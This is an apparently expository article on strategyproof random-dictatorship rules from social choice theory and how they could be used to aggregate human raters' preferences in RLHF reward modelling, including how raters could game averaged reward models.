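The one-voter parts come from the least that a single rater's vote can add to an option's chance of winning a contest. The vote adds 1/8 if neither of the other raters supports the option, 1/2 if one does, and 1/8 if both do, so the minimum is 1/8. Each contest takes place with probability 1/3, so a rater adds at least 1/24 to an option's overall chance for each rival they rank below it. This comes to 2/24 for their first choice, 1/24 for their second and nothing for their last.

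The remainder is the extra influence a rater has when the other two disagree. This is 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8 in a contest, or 1/8 after multiplying by the 1/3 chance of drawing that pair. In each of the three two-option parts, this 1/8 goes to the majority's choice.

| Part | a | b | c | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 | 6/24 |
| Three one-voter parts | 4/24 | 3/24 | 2/24 | 9/24 |
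| Three two-option parts | 6/24 | 3/24 | 0 | 9/24 |
| **Whole scheme** | **12/24** | **8/24** | **4/24** | **1** |

A developer could run the same scheme by picking an option uniformly with probability 1/4, drawing one in proportion to Borda scores with probability 3/8, and using the pair draw with probability 3/8. The original description was already a mixture of three noisy two-option votes. Gibbard's formula gives a different mixture because it assigns to the one-voter parts every shift of probability that a rater can guarantee alone. Applied to the five-rater coin toss between the ballot draw and the pair draw, the formula returns the original weights of 1/10 for each rater and 1/6 for each pair. No single rater can be sure of swinging a majority vote among five, so the pair draw contributes nothing to the one-voter parts.

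### What changes when raters can declare ties

The exact statement fails for a serial dictatorship, in which a second rater chooses among the options that a first rater ties for first place. Gibbard shows by elimination that no mixture can reproduce this rule when there are at least three options. A mixture that included a two-option rule would always put some probability on a fixed pair, but the first rater can reduce that probability to zero by ranking a third option first. A mixture that included anyone else's one-voter rule would sometimes deny the first rater their favorite, which a serial dictatorship never does. The only remaining mixtures always ignore the second rater, whereas a serial dictatorship uses the second rater's ranking to break the first rater's ties.

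If raters can tie options, the proof fails at the isolation step. Suppose the first rater ties a and b. The second rater's choice between a and b decides the outcome if the first rater ranks both above c, but has no effect if the first rater ranks both below c. So the effect of the second rater swapping a and b depends on where the first rater puts c. This can't happen with strict rankings, because c can pass only one of the two options at a time, and the other's probability stays fixed in the meantime. When a and b are tied, c passes both at once and both probabilities can change.

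On ballots without ties, a strategyproof rule must still match a fixed mixture. Gibbard shows that a dictator, who always gets their favorite among the possible outcomes when no ballot has ties, still gets one of their favorites when raters declare ties.

A developer who wants to accept ties can use random serial dictatorship. It puts the raters in a random order and lets each one narrow the remaining options to those they like best. If several options are left at the end, the rule draws one of them uniformly. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, note that this rule remains strategyproof but can produce a lottery that everyone would happily exchange for another. Their example has four raters, with tied options in braces:

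- {a, c}, b, d
- {b, d}, a, c
- a, d, b, c
- b, c, a, d

Random serial dictatorship chooses a and b with probability 5/12 each, and c and d with probability 1/12 each. All four raters would be better off with a fair coin toss between a and b, whatever their exact utilities. Options c and d can win because a rater who is indifferent between a and c may leave the choice to someone who prefers c.

Changing the tie-breaking procedure can't fully solve this. Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four raters and four options, no extension of random dictatorship to ties can treat all raters alike and all options alike, avoid such lotteries, and be strategyproof. This holds even under the weaker standard of strategyproofness, which rules out only lies that benefit the rater on every utility scale.

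### Shorter proofs of the random dictatorship result

Later authors have mostly looked for shorter proofs of a corollary, which says that with at least three options, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof schemes that are efficient, meaning that they never pick an option everyone ranks below the same other option. *A Geometric Proof of Gibbard's Random Dictatorship Theorem* (Duggan, 1996) proves it in five pages. *An alternative direct proof of Gibbard’s random dictatorship theorem* (Tanaka, 2003) stays close to Gibbard's approach but is simpler because it covers only the efficient case.

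Aanund Hylland first proved a stronger result in an unpublished 1980 paper, and Dutta and colleagues later gave a short proof. The result applies to ballots that report utilities, as long as each rater has a single favorite, and requires only that an option is certain to win if every rater likes it best.

The proof starts with two raters. Suppose the first rater's favorite is a, and the second's is b, with a almost as good. The second rater could get a for certain by claiming to like it best. An honest report must therefore give the second rater a lottery nearly as good as a, which is possible only if a and b together get almost all the probability. The split between a and b can't depend on the rest of the first rater's report, or that rater would choose whichever report gave a more probability. Further steps show that the split is the same for every pair of favorites and that no other option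 gets any probability, even when the raters are far from indifferent between the two favorites. To extend the result to more raters, the proof treats two raters with identical reports as one and adds raters one at a time.

Near-indifference is essential here as well. If two different utilities must always be at least η apart, on a scale from 0 to 1, other strategyproof schemes become possible. Dutta and colleagues construct one for two raters and three options. If the raters have opposite favorites but both value the middle option at 1/2 or more, the scheme can give that option a probability of up to η/(1 + η). That maximum is 20% for η = 1/4 and about 1.5% for η = 1/64. As η shrinks toward zero, any converging sequence of strategyproof schemes that respect unanimity approaches a random dictatorship.

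The exception applies only if the raters' true utilities are this coarse. A developer can't create it by asking for scores on a five-point scale, because a rater may still care about differences too small for the scale to record.

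## What is left when the rule must also be efficient

Some strategyproof rules, such as the pair draw, can leave out an option that every rater likes best. A developer can exclude such results by requiring ex post Pareto efficiency, meaning that an option has no chance of winning if every rater ranks the same other option above it. With three or more options, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that meets this requirement.

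### Why only random dictatorship remains

Gibbard derives this from the main theorem as Corollary 1 and credits it to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein:

*If there are at least three options, every strategyproof and ex post Pareto efficient decision scheme is a probability mixture of dictatorships.*

By the main theorem, the scheme is a mixture of one-voter rules and two-option rules, each with a positive weight. Probabilities can't be negative, so an option with zero probability under the scheme has zero probability under every rule in the mixture.

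Suppose one part of the scheme chooses only between x and y. The raters could all rank a third option z above both. Efficiency would then require x and y to have zero probability, but this part must choose one of them. So an efficient scheme contains no two-option parts.

A one-voter part depends only on one rater's ballot, say rater k's. If k and all the other raters rank x above y, an efficient rule must give y zero probability. The other raters' ballots don't affect this part, so whenever k ranks x above y, y has no chance in this part however the others vote. The same reasoning excludes every option except k's favorite, which makes k a dictator within this part.

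The proof needs the third option. With only two options, majority vote is strategyproof and efficient without being a random dictatorship.

The same result holds if the developer requires only unanimity, which is weaker than efficiency and means that an option is certain to win if every rater ranks it first. A two-option part fails this requirement when everyone's favorite is a third option. A one-voter part must pick rater k's favorite when the others share that favorite, and because it depends only on k's ranking, it must always pick k's favorite. So a developer who wants honest reports and a guaranteed win for a unanimous favorite must use random dictatorship.

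The only remaining choice is how much weight each rater gets. If one rater ranks x first and all the others rank z first, x's probability equals that rater's weight. A rule that treats raters alike must give x the same probability whoever that rater is, so with n raters every weight is 1/n. A developer can also use unequal weights, for instance to make a small sample match a larger population, but must fix them without looking at the ballots. A quality filter might give more weight to raters who often agree with the majority. The resulting rule still respects unanimity but is no longer a random dictatorship, so by Corollary 1 someone can manipulate it.

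When the rule treats all raters equally and all options equally, the same conclusion follows from the two-component description in Barberà's *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework* (1979). Suppose all n raters rank the same option first and option y second. The component based on places on the ballot gives y a probability of n × a₂, so efficiency requires a₂ = 0, and only first places can count. The component based on pairwise counts gives y at least (m − 2) × bₙ, because everyone prefers y to m − 2 of the m options. Since bₙ is always positive, this component must have zero weight when there are three or more options.

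### Tolerating a little inefficiency

A developer might accept a small chance of a bad option in exchange for a better rule. Brandt and colleagues prove that this gains little. Call an option dominated if every rater ranks the same other option above it. If a strategyproof rule for m ≥ 3 options never gives a dominated option a probability above (1 − ε)/m, then the rule is a mixture that uses random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With four options and a limit of 5%, that probability is at least 80%. With ten options, the same limit is less strict, since a uniform draw gives each option only 10%, and the probability is at least 50%.

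Favoring majority winners involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a strategyproof rule guarantees a probability α to any option that beats all others by majority vote. With at least four options and five raters, the rule must sometimes give a dominated option a probability of at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1), where m is the number of options. With five options, guaranteeing the majority winner 20% means a dominated option sometimes gets at least 15%.

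Relaxing the honesty requirement helps much more. Brandt and Lederer study a weaker standard that rules out only lies that benefit the rater on every utility scale that fits their true ranking. Under this standard, some rules always choose the majority winner when there is one and keep the probability of choosing dominated options as low as the designer likes.

### The compromise that a draw misses

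Ex post efficiency considers each option separately, so a lottery can pass this test even though everyone would prefer a different lottery. Zeckhauser's example, with the options renamed x, y and z, shows this for two voters with opposite favorites.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater's utility | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second rater's utility | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

No option here is dominated, but choosing y for certain instead of a fair draw would raise both raters' expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9. A rule is ex ante Pareto efficient if it never leaves such a gain unused, so that no other lottery would give everyone higher expected utility. Gibbard's Corollary 2 states what this stronger requirement costs:

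*If there are at least three options, every strategyproof and ex ante Pareto efficient decision scheme is the dictatorship of one fixed rater.*

The proof first shows that ex ante efficiency implies ex post efficiency. If a lottery gives some probability to a dominated option, moving that probability to the option everyone prefers makes everyone better off. Corollary 1 therefore applies, and the rule must be a random dictatorship.

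Next, suppose that more than one rater has a positive weight, and let α be the weight of one of them, rater k. Gibbard constructs utilities for which everyone would rather have y:

- Rater k values x at 1, y at more than α, and z at 0.
- Every other rater values z at 1, y at more than 1 − α, and x at 0.
- Everyone values all remaining options below 0.

The draw picks x with probability α and z with probability 1 − α. It gives k an expected utility of α and everyone else 1 − α, so every rater would be better off with y for certain. The developer can rule out such cases only by giving one rater a weight of 1.

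The utilities needed for the construction depend on how the group divides. If one of ten equally weighted raters disagrees with the other nine, y must be worth more than 0.1 to the lone rater and more than 0.9 to each of the others. If the group divides evenly, y only has to be worth more than 0.5 to each rater.

A fixed dictatorship is ex ante efficient because any other lottery would give the dictator something worse than their favorite. It gives the other raters no influence, so ex ante efficiency is a poor guide on its own. A developer who wants to give several raters influence and an incentive to report honestly has to accept that the lottery will sometimes pass over a good compromise.

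The loss can be large. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favorite but share the same second choice among 1,001 options. Random dictatorship never picks that second choice, even if every voter likes it almost as much as their favorite.

### When raters coordinate

The two raters in the example could reach the compromise themselves by both naming y as their favorite.

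| First rater names | Second rater names | First rater's expected utility | Second rater's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (honest) | z (honest) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y | z (honest) | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| x (honest) | y | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| y | y | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A rater who names y alone drops from 0.5 to 0.45, as strategyproofness requires. If both name y, each gets 0.9. Random dictatorship therefore protects against lies by individuals but not by groups.

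Such an agreement is hard to keep because either rater can get 0.95 by voting honestly if the other names y as agreed. Secret ballots make breaking the agreement more tempting, since neither rater can check what the other did. Raters who can show each other their ballots, or who work together over many rounds, have a better chance of enforcing the agreement.

The deal in this example benefits everyone, but a group can also gain at others' expense. If a third rater joins who values x at 1, z at 0.8 and y at 0, then with honest ballots and equal weights, x wins with probability 2/3 and z with 1/3. If the first two raters both name y, y wins with probability 2/3 and x with 1/3. The first rater's expected utility rises from 0.67 to 0.93 and the second's from 0.33 to 0.6, but the third's falls from 0.93 to 0.33. The third rater loses slightly more than the other two gain together.

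The weights limit how much harm a group can do. Under random dictatorship, a group with 10% of the weight controls exactly 10% of the probability, whatever its members report. Under a rule that picks the option with the most votes, the same group can change the outcome completely when the vote is close.

A strategyproof and ex post efficient rule can resist manipulation by groups only if one rater has all the weight. Otherwise, under the utilities in the proof of Corollary 2, the raters can all name y and all gain. A fixed dictatorship does resist groups, because the dictator can't gain from a lie and the other raters' ballots have no effect. Barberà studied group manipulation of decision schemes more generally in *A Note on Group Strategy-Proof Decision Schemes* (1979).

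### Why the rankings don't reveal the loss

In the example, the raters' rankings x, y, z and z, y, x don't show that y is a good compromise, because both raters would give the same rankings if they valued y at only 0.4 and preferred the draw.

The same holds for every set of strict rankings. Whatever lottery a random dictatorship produces, no other lottery is better for all raters on every utility scale that fits their rankings. To see why, list a rater's options from best to worst, with utilities u₁ > u₂ > … > uₘ, and let Pₖ be the probability that one of the top k options wins. The rater's expected utility is

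uₘ + (u₁ − u₂)P₁ + (u₂ − u₃)P₂ + … + (uₘ₋₁ − uₘ)Pₘ₋₁.

The ranking implies only that the differences in parentheses are positive. If a new lottery lowers any Pₖ, the rater is worse off on a scale where the gap after the k-th option is large enough. So the new lottery is at least as good on every scale that fits the ranking exactly when it lowers none of these probabilities. Brandt and Lederer also use this equivalence.

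Another lottery is at least as good as the draw for everyone in this sense only if it gives each rater's favorite at least as much probability as the draw does. The draw already gives all its probability to the raters' favorites, so the other lottery can't raise one favorite's probability without lowering another's. It must therefore be identical to the draw.

The loss therefore appears only when strength of preference counts. This argument requires each rater to have a single favorite, so it doesn't extend to random serial dictatorship when raters declare ties.

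### Ballots that record strength of preference

If rankings don't show which options are good compromises, a developer could also ask raters how strongly they feel about each option. But raters can misreport the strength of their preferences as well as their rankings.

Suppose a rule for two raters uses a fair draw unless both report a value above 0.5 for an option that is neither rater's favorite, in which case it picks that option. In the example, the rule picks y, and both raters get 0.9. Now suppose the first rater actually likes y best and values x at 0.5 and z at 0, while the second rater's utilities stay the same. If both are honest, no option qualifies as a compromise, so the rule draws between y and z, and the first rater expects 0.5. But if the first rater pretends to like x best and to value y at 0.9, the rule picks y as the compromise for certain.

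The developer could remove this incentive by letting a rater's favorite count as a compromise too, so that y wins in the second case even when both raters are honest. But then the second rater gains by lying. An honest report gives this rater 0.9, while claiming that y is worth only 0.1 brings back the draw between y and z, which is worth 0.95.

Hylland's theorem shows that if a unanimous favorite must be certain to win, a strategyproof rule can use the reported utilities only to identify each rater's favorite.

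Other ballot formats don't help either, if each rater has only finitely many possible ballots. Gibbard's 1978 theorem assumes only that each rater, whatever their utilities, has some ballot that is best regardless of what the others do. This condition applies even when it isn't clear what an honest ballot would be. Every rule that meets it is a mixture of one-voter and two-option rules, at least when raters use such best ballots. The result covers approval votes, scores on a fixed scale and sets of pairwise comparisons. For example, a rater who answers ten comparisons has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ballots. If a unanimous favorite must also win, the argument for Corollary 1 again leaves only random dictatorship.

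A developer who gives up unanimity has more rules to choose from. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Rules for Expected Utility Maximizers* (Barberà and colleagues, 1998) describes a large class of strategyproof rules for voters who maximize expected utility. Zeckhauser's rule, for example, gives the middle of a voter's three options more probability when the voter reports a higher value for it. If the developer applies this rule to one of the two raters in the example, chosen at random, y wins with probability 0.34, and x and z with 0.33 each. Each rater's expected utility is then 0.636 instead of 0.5.

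But the reported utilities account for almost none of this gain. Drawing an option with probability proportional to its Borda score uses only the rankings and gives each rater 0.633. Both rules do better than random dictatorship here mainly because they always give some probability to second choices. They do worse when the raters agree on a favorite, which then wins with a probability of at most 0.6 under Zeckhauser's rule and 2/3 under the Borda draw.

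No one has an explicit description of all the strategyproof rules for expected-utility voters. In 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues still called finding one a long-standing open problem, citing Barberà's survey *Strategy-proof social choice*. But a rule is known to be strategyproof exactly when each rater in effect faces a menu of lotteries that depends only on the others' reports, and always gets their favorite lottery from it. Under random dictatorship with n equally weighted raters, each rater's menu lets them assign a probability of 1/n to any option, while the others' favorites determine the rest. It is hard to find new rules with this condition, because the same lottery has to be every rater's best choice from their own menu. Hylland's theorem already covers the rules that respect unanimity, so the open part concerns rules that sometimes deny raters an option they all like best.

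### Budgets and shortlists

The results so far assume that a rater might have any preferences over a finite list of options, but a developer may know more about the raters' preferences than that. Suppose raters must divide a fixed total weight among accuracy, warmth and brevity in a reward function. Each rater has an ideal division, and any two divisions can be mixed to form a compromise. Averaging the raters' ideals isn't strategyproof, however. If one rater wants 50% for accuracy and another wants 30%, the average is 40%, and the first rater can raise it to 50% by asking for 70%.

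*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2002) studies problems of this kind, such as dividing a public budget among several projects. It assumes that each person has one ideal point and strictly convex preferences, meaning that a mixture of two equally good points is better than either. Even so, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is a random dictatorship. The result requires at least two dimensions, as in a division among three goals. On a single scale, a developer can use the median of the raters' ideal points instead. The result also doesn't cover raters whose utility is a weighted sum of features, because their preferences aren't strictly convex.

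The draw can be especially bad for raters in these settings, because a compromise always exists. Suppose two raters' ideal points are 1 unit apart, and each rater's utility is 1 − d², where d is the distance from their ideal to the chosen point. A fair draw between the two ideals gives each rater 0.5 on average, while the midpoint would give each 0.75.

Another possibility is to let the raters choose a shortlist and leave the final decision to a later procedure. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, analyze rules that use chance to select the shortlist. If raters may hold different beliefs about which option the later procedure will pick, the only strategyproof and unanimous rules are again random dictatorships, and every shortlist contains a single option.

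More rules become possible if every option on the shortlist has an equal chance in the final step. The developer can then draw a pair of raters with fixed probabilities and shortlist each one's favorite. With at least four options, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity has this form, provided the draw may pick the same rater twice. With exactly three options and at least four raters, Karmokar and colleagues find additional rules that base an option's probability on which raters rank it first.

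Shortlisting the favorites of a drawn pair of raters still misses the compromise y in the two-rater example, because the shortlist can contain only x and z. After the final coin toss, each rater's favorite has the same chance of being chosen as under a random dictatorship with suitable weights. If the developer replaces the coin toss with a test of the shortlisted models, raters may form different beliefs about which model will pass, and the guarantee for paired favorites no longer applies.

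## Drawing one rater for each model or each answer

Under random dictatorship, the drawn rater gets their favorite option, so a developer has to decide what counts as an option. If the options are whole models, the developer draws once, and that rater's favorite model answers every prompt. If they are single answers, the developer draws again for each prompt.

### One draw for the whole model

To draw one rater for a whole model, a developer would proceed as follows:

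1. Recruit the raters and fix each one's chance of selection, for instance 1/n each for n raters.
2. Give each rater a set of comparisons and store their choices separately. Which comparisons a rater sees must not depend on what the other raters answer.
3. Draw one rater with the fixed chances.
4. Fit a reward model to that rater's choices alone and train the policy on it.

After the draw, only the drawn rater's choices affect the model. Each draw therefore gives a one-voter rule, and the procedure mixes these rules with fixed probabilities. Raters do best by reporting honestly as long as training turns the drawn rater's honest report into the model that rater likes best. The reward fit and the KL penalty can prevent this.

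The developer can also draw the rater before collecting judgments and pay only that rater. This doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest, because a rater who knows they alone decide has even less reason to lie. But it makes that rater an obvious target for bribery or pressure.

### One draw for each answer

The alternative uses the same separate data and fixed weights, but the developer trains a separate policy for each rater and keeps them all. When a prompt arrives, the system draws a rater and returns an answer from that rater's policy.

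Drawing a rater for each answer is again a mixture of one-voter rules on any single prompt. The guarantee extends to the whole deployment if a rater's utility is the average of their utilities from the individual answers. A rater with 10% of the weight then controls a tenth of the probability on every prompt and does best by reporting honestly. The guarantee could fail for a rater who cares how answers fit together, for instance whether two users get the same advice.

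If utilities average in this way, both procedures give each rater the same expected utility. Suppose one of ten equally weighted raters wants the system to refuse all medical questions. Drawing one rater for the whole model gives a 10% chance that the released model refuses every medical question, while drawing a rater for each answer makes the system refuse about 10% of them.

In a long conversation, it makes sense to draw one rater at the start. Switching raters halfway could produce contradictory replies, and it takes extra computing time. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) notes that a system can't reuse its stored processing of earlier text after switching from one fine-tuned variant to another.

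### Why the weights must come first

Wojtowicz and colleagues allow any weights, and raters don't need to know them, but the developer must fix them before the reports arrive. If a developer instead weights each rater by the number of raters who share their favorite, an option with v supporters gets v shares from each of them, or v² in total. This is the squared-vote rule, which rewards some false reports.

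Reports can also affect the weights less obviously. If the developer picks a comparison at random and follows the rater who judged it, raters gain influence by judging more comparisons. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, prevent this in their own training method by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater judged.

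If the developer tests the finished model and draws another rater when it fails, a rater whose true favorite would fail can gain by reporting a milder one. The developer should exclude unacceptable models or answers before the draw, so that every rater chooses from the same fixed set of options.

Quality checks are safe if they use questions that have known answers and play no part in training. Demographic weights are safe only if raters can't change them. If the developer takes age or religion from a questionnaire, a rater could lie on it to raise their chance of selection, though they would still have no reason to lie about which answers they prefer.

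### What the procedures need in data and computing

Both procedures need enough judgments from each rater to learn that person's preferences, which is hard to get from existing data. Sana and colleagues' version of PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of model answers, has 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters, or about 41 each. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate set of feature weights to each person in four other datasets and tested the weights on choices left out of the fit.

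| Choices about | Features | Comparisons per person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 480 | 87.8% |
| Food donations | 7 | 45 | 79.5% |
| Language model answers | 15 | 57 | 74.5% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 69 | 60.1% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and perfect prediction isn't possible because people in the kidney study changed their answers on 6.9% of the comparisons they saw again. These fits estimate at most 20 numbers per person, while a neural reward model has far more parameters.

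According to *PerSPL* (2026), existing personal reward models share information across users to make up for short histories. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds each rater's reward from a few shared reward functions, so a new rater adds only a few weights to estimate. It cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate these weights.

Sharing can break the guarantee, however. If the developer fits the shared functions to everyone's choices, one rater's report can change another rater's reward model, so the parts of the mixture are no longer one-voter rules. To avoid this, the developer can fit the shared functions to data from people outside the draw and freeze them before the raters in the draw report anything. Freedman's system already does this for raters who join later, as an efficient way to keep up with changing values.

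The two procedures differ more in the computation they need than in the data. Drawing once takes one reward fit and one training run, while drawing for each answer takes a fit and a run for every rater. The developer can save a great deal of computation by training adapters instead of full models. The usual kind, LoRA, freezes the base model's weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) gives 32 to 128 as the typical rank, which is the width of the thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 adds 262,144 numbers to the original 16.8 million, or 1.6%, and one of rank 128 adds 6.3%.

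A server can process requests for different adapters in the same batch, though this takes some extra arithmetic for each token. A developer who draws only once can avoid the extra arithmetic by merging the drawn rater's adapter into the base model.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than storage. *SimGuide* (2026) compares adapters for each of ten simulated users with three adapters for work, family and health. Both sets clearly improved on the base model at a planning task, but the topic adapters scored slightly higher. A developer who pools raters by topic would lose the guarantee, because each adapter would then depend on several people's reports.

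One can keep it with less compute by drawing a panel of, say, 20 raters before anyone reports, training an adapter for each, and drawing one adapter for each prompt. If the chances are equal in both draws, every rater has the same overall weight as before.

### Replacing the lottery with one model

A language model already answers at random, so a single model might replace the whole collection. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, y and z. Raters with 60% of the weight prefer y and the rest prefer z. Drawing a rater gives y with probability 0.6, so the single model must also give y with probability 0.6. If the model chooses between the answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities, y's reward must exceed z's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. A Bradley–Terry fit produces the same gap when 60% of comparisons favor y.

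The gap depends only on the weight behind each answer, not on how strongly the raters feel. In a policy trained with a KL penalty, β times the reward gap must equal 0.405 if the two answers start out equally likely, so at β = 20 the reward gap is only 0.02. The developer must also sample from the model's probabilities, because a system that always returns the likelier answer would return y every time.

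Averaging the raters' reward models doesn't give the same result. Suppose the 60% of raters who prefer y give it a lead of 2, while the other 40% give z a lead of 5. The average lead for y is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, so the model answers y only 31% of the time. If the second group claims a lead of 10, this falls to 6%. To prevent this, the developer has to combine the raters' choices without counting how strong their preferences are.

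### Measuring a model by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues extend the 60/40 calculation to many prompts. They assume that every query in deployment is a choice between two answers, and that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They then summarize a model by its impact, a vector with one number per feature:

impact = average over queries of (features of y − features of z) × (probability of y − 1/2).

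The impact measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. A rater's gain or loss relative to the coin flip is the sum of the impact's components, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature.

In the earlier example with two features, accuracy and warmth, answer a has (1/2, 1/2) and b has (3/4, 0). The difference a − b is (−1/4, 1/2), so a model that always answers a has an impact of half that, (−1/8, 1/4). The first rater, who values only accuracy, loses 1/8 relative to a coin flip, and the second, who values only warmth, gains 1/4. A model that always answers b has the opposite impact.

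Each rater's ideal model picks that rater's preferred answer on every query. Random dictatorship draws a rater and uses their ideal model, so its expected impact is the weighted average of the raters' ideal impacts. Since each rater's welfare is linear in the impact, this average determines everyone's expected welfare, which is therefore the same whether the developer draws one rater for the whole model or a new one for each query.

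Proposition 2 in the paper states that this random dictatorship is strategyproof and unanimous. On each query, the probability of an answer is the total weight of the raters who prefer it. As in the ballot draw, a false report can only move a rater's own weight to an answer they like less, while an honest report puts that weight on the answer they prefer for every query. If all raters have the same preferences, the rule always selects the answer they prefer, so it is unanimous.

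By Theorem 3, a single set of model parameters can replace the lottery and give every rater the same expected welfare as the random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The proof has two steps. First, the achievable impacts form a convex set, so the weighted average of the raters' ideal impacts lies inside it or on its boundary. Second, every impact in the interior corresponds to exactly one set of parameters, apart from changes that affect no query.

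When the target gives some answer zero probability, the developer can approach the target but not reach it. If there is a single query and all raters prefer y, the model should answer y with certainty, but no finite reward gap achieves that. A gap of 4.6 gives y a probability of 99%, and a gap of 6.9 gives 99.9%.

The developer can find the parameters with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit on the deployment queries, counting each rater's preferred answer as a choice with that rater's weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same mathematics to describe ordinary RLHF as a rule that follows a random labeler.

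The single model matches the lottery's average welfare, but it may answer individual queries differently. Suppose answers differ only in length. A rater with weight 0.6 gains 1 for each extra unit of length, and another with weight 0.4 loses 1. The answers differ by one unit on half the queries and by three units on the other half.

| | Longer answer, one-unit queries | Longer answer, three-unit queries | First rater's gain over a coin flip | Second rater's gain |
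|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a rater | 60% | 60% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Single model | 54% | 62% | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The model has only one parameter here, its reward per unit of length, so it can't set both probabilities to 60%. Its probability of favoring the longer answer is below 60% on the one-unit queries and, to compensate, above 60% on the others.

### When a prompt has more than two answers

The assumption of two answers per query matters most, since a language model can answer a prompt in many ways. In the earlier example with five raters, the ballot draw picks b with probability 0.2, and a and c with probability 0.4 each. But b wins the most pairwise comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit to all pairs gives b the highest reward. A single policy could still match the ballot draw's probabilities, but the developer would have to train it on the raters' favorite answers instead of their pairwise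 choices, and Theorem 3 doesn't cover that kind of training.

The other assumptions are easier to relax or test. The theorem requires a fixed set of features, so it applies exactly if the developer freezes the model's internal representation and trains only a final linear layer. If training also changes the representation, the guarantee is approximate. The developer must also know roughly which queries users will send and already have accurate estimates of the raters' preferences. Utilities can be nonlinear in the raw features, because the developer can add squares or products of those features. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squares, predictions improved on both measures only for the kidney data.

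### The closest systems so far

No published language model appears to have been built with either procedure. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated welfare from fitted preferences and did not train a language model.

The closest trained system is the "Hard Panel" of Sana and colleagues. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM raters by lottery, with quotas to match the US population, and trained Llama models of three sizes on the panel's 5,737 comparisons. An AI judge applied principles chosen by a representative US panel and, 61.8% of the time, preferred the largest Hard Panel model's answers to those of a model trained on all the data. But training pooled the panel's judgments, so a panel member could still gain by exaggerating. The experiment also used only one panel, so it doesn't show how much the model would change with another draw.

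In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) describe a system that draws a policy for each request from a weighted mixture. They learn the mixture from the share of raters who prefer each answer, without recording who chose what, so one person's judgment can affect every policy in it. In their experiments, they trained up to eight reward models per dataset and used them to pick the best of 100 sampled answers, instead of training a policy for each reward model.

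Other systems use different voting rules. In Freedman's, a jury of personal reward models votes on each answer, mainly by instant runoff. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses a lottery, but bases its probabilities on the pairwise results between answers instead of drawing a rater.

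## Drawing one rater for each comparison or each training step

A developer can also draw raters at random during training, choosing either one rater's reward model for each training step or one rater to judge each comparison. Both methods need only one policy and one training run, so they take far fewer resources than keeping a policy for every rater. But a training run involves thousands of draws, and their effects average into a model that reflects a blend of all the reports. Raters can often shift this blend by lying.

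### A new rater at every training step

Suppose the developer has a separate reward model rₖ for each rater k, with fixed weights wₖ that sum to 1. At each step, the system draws a rater with these weights, the policy writes some answers, and the drawn rater's reward model scores them. The developer then moves the policy's parameters along the gradient, the direction in which the average score rises fastest. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this is the same update as in ordinary training on example text, except that each generated answer counts in proportion to its reward. Rater k's gradient is

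gₖ = average over the policy's answers y of rₖ(y) × ∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability of answer y and ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely.

The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, so the average gradient over the draw is

Σₖ wₖgₖ = average over y of [Σₖ wₖrₖ(y)] × ∇ log π(y).

When the system draws one rater at random for each training step, that rater's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the raters' mean reward. A single step may point the wrong way, but the errors cancel over many steps. On a single prompt, small steps therefore lead the policy toward the answer with the highest mean reward, as if the developer had averaged the reward models before training. The draw adds noise to the gradient but gives no rater a guaranteed share of the outcome. A KL penalty doesn't change this argument, because its gradient is the same whichever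 rater the system draws.

As with reward models averaged before training, exaggeration then pays. The table shows an example with two equally weighted raters.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's reward | 1 | 0 |
| Second rater's true reward | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Mean, honest reports** | **0.5** | **0.3** |
| Second rater's false report | 0 | 2 |
| **Mean after the false report** | **0.5** | **1** |

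Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ, chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and starts at 50%. The first rater's gradient is then 0.25 and the second's is −0.15. The system draws each rater half the time, but the first rater's steps are larger, so the average gradient is 0.05 and the policy drifts toward A. With a step size of 0.1, the average drift brings A to 90% after about 660 steps. If the second rater reports (0, 2), their gradient becomes −0.5, and B reaches 90% after about 270 steps. The second rater's true utility ends up near 0.6 instead of near zero.

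If the developer had drawn one rater for the whole model, A and B would each have had a 50% chance. The second rater would have expected 0.3, and exaggerating would have changed nothing.

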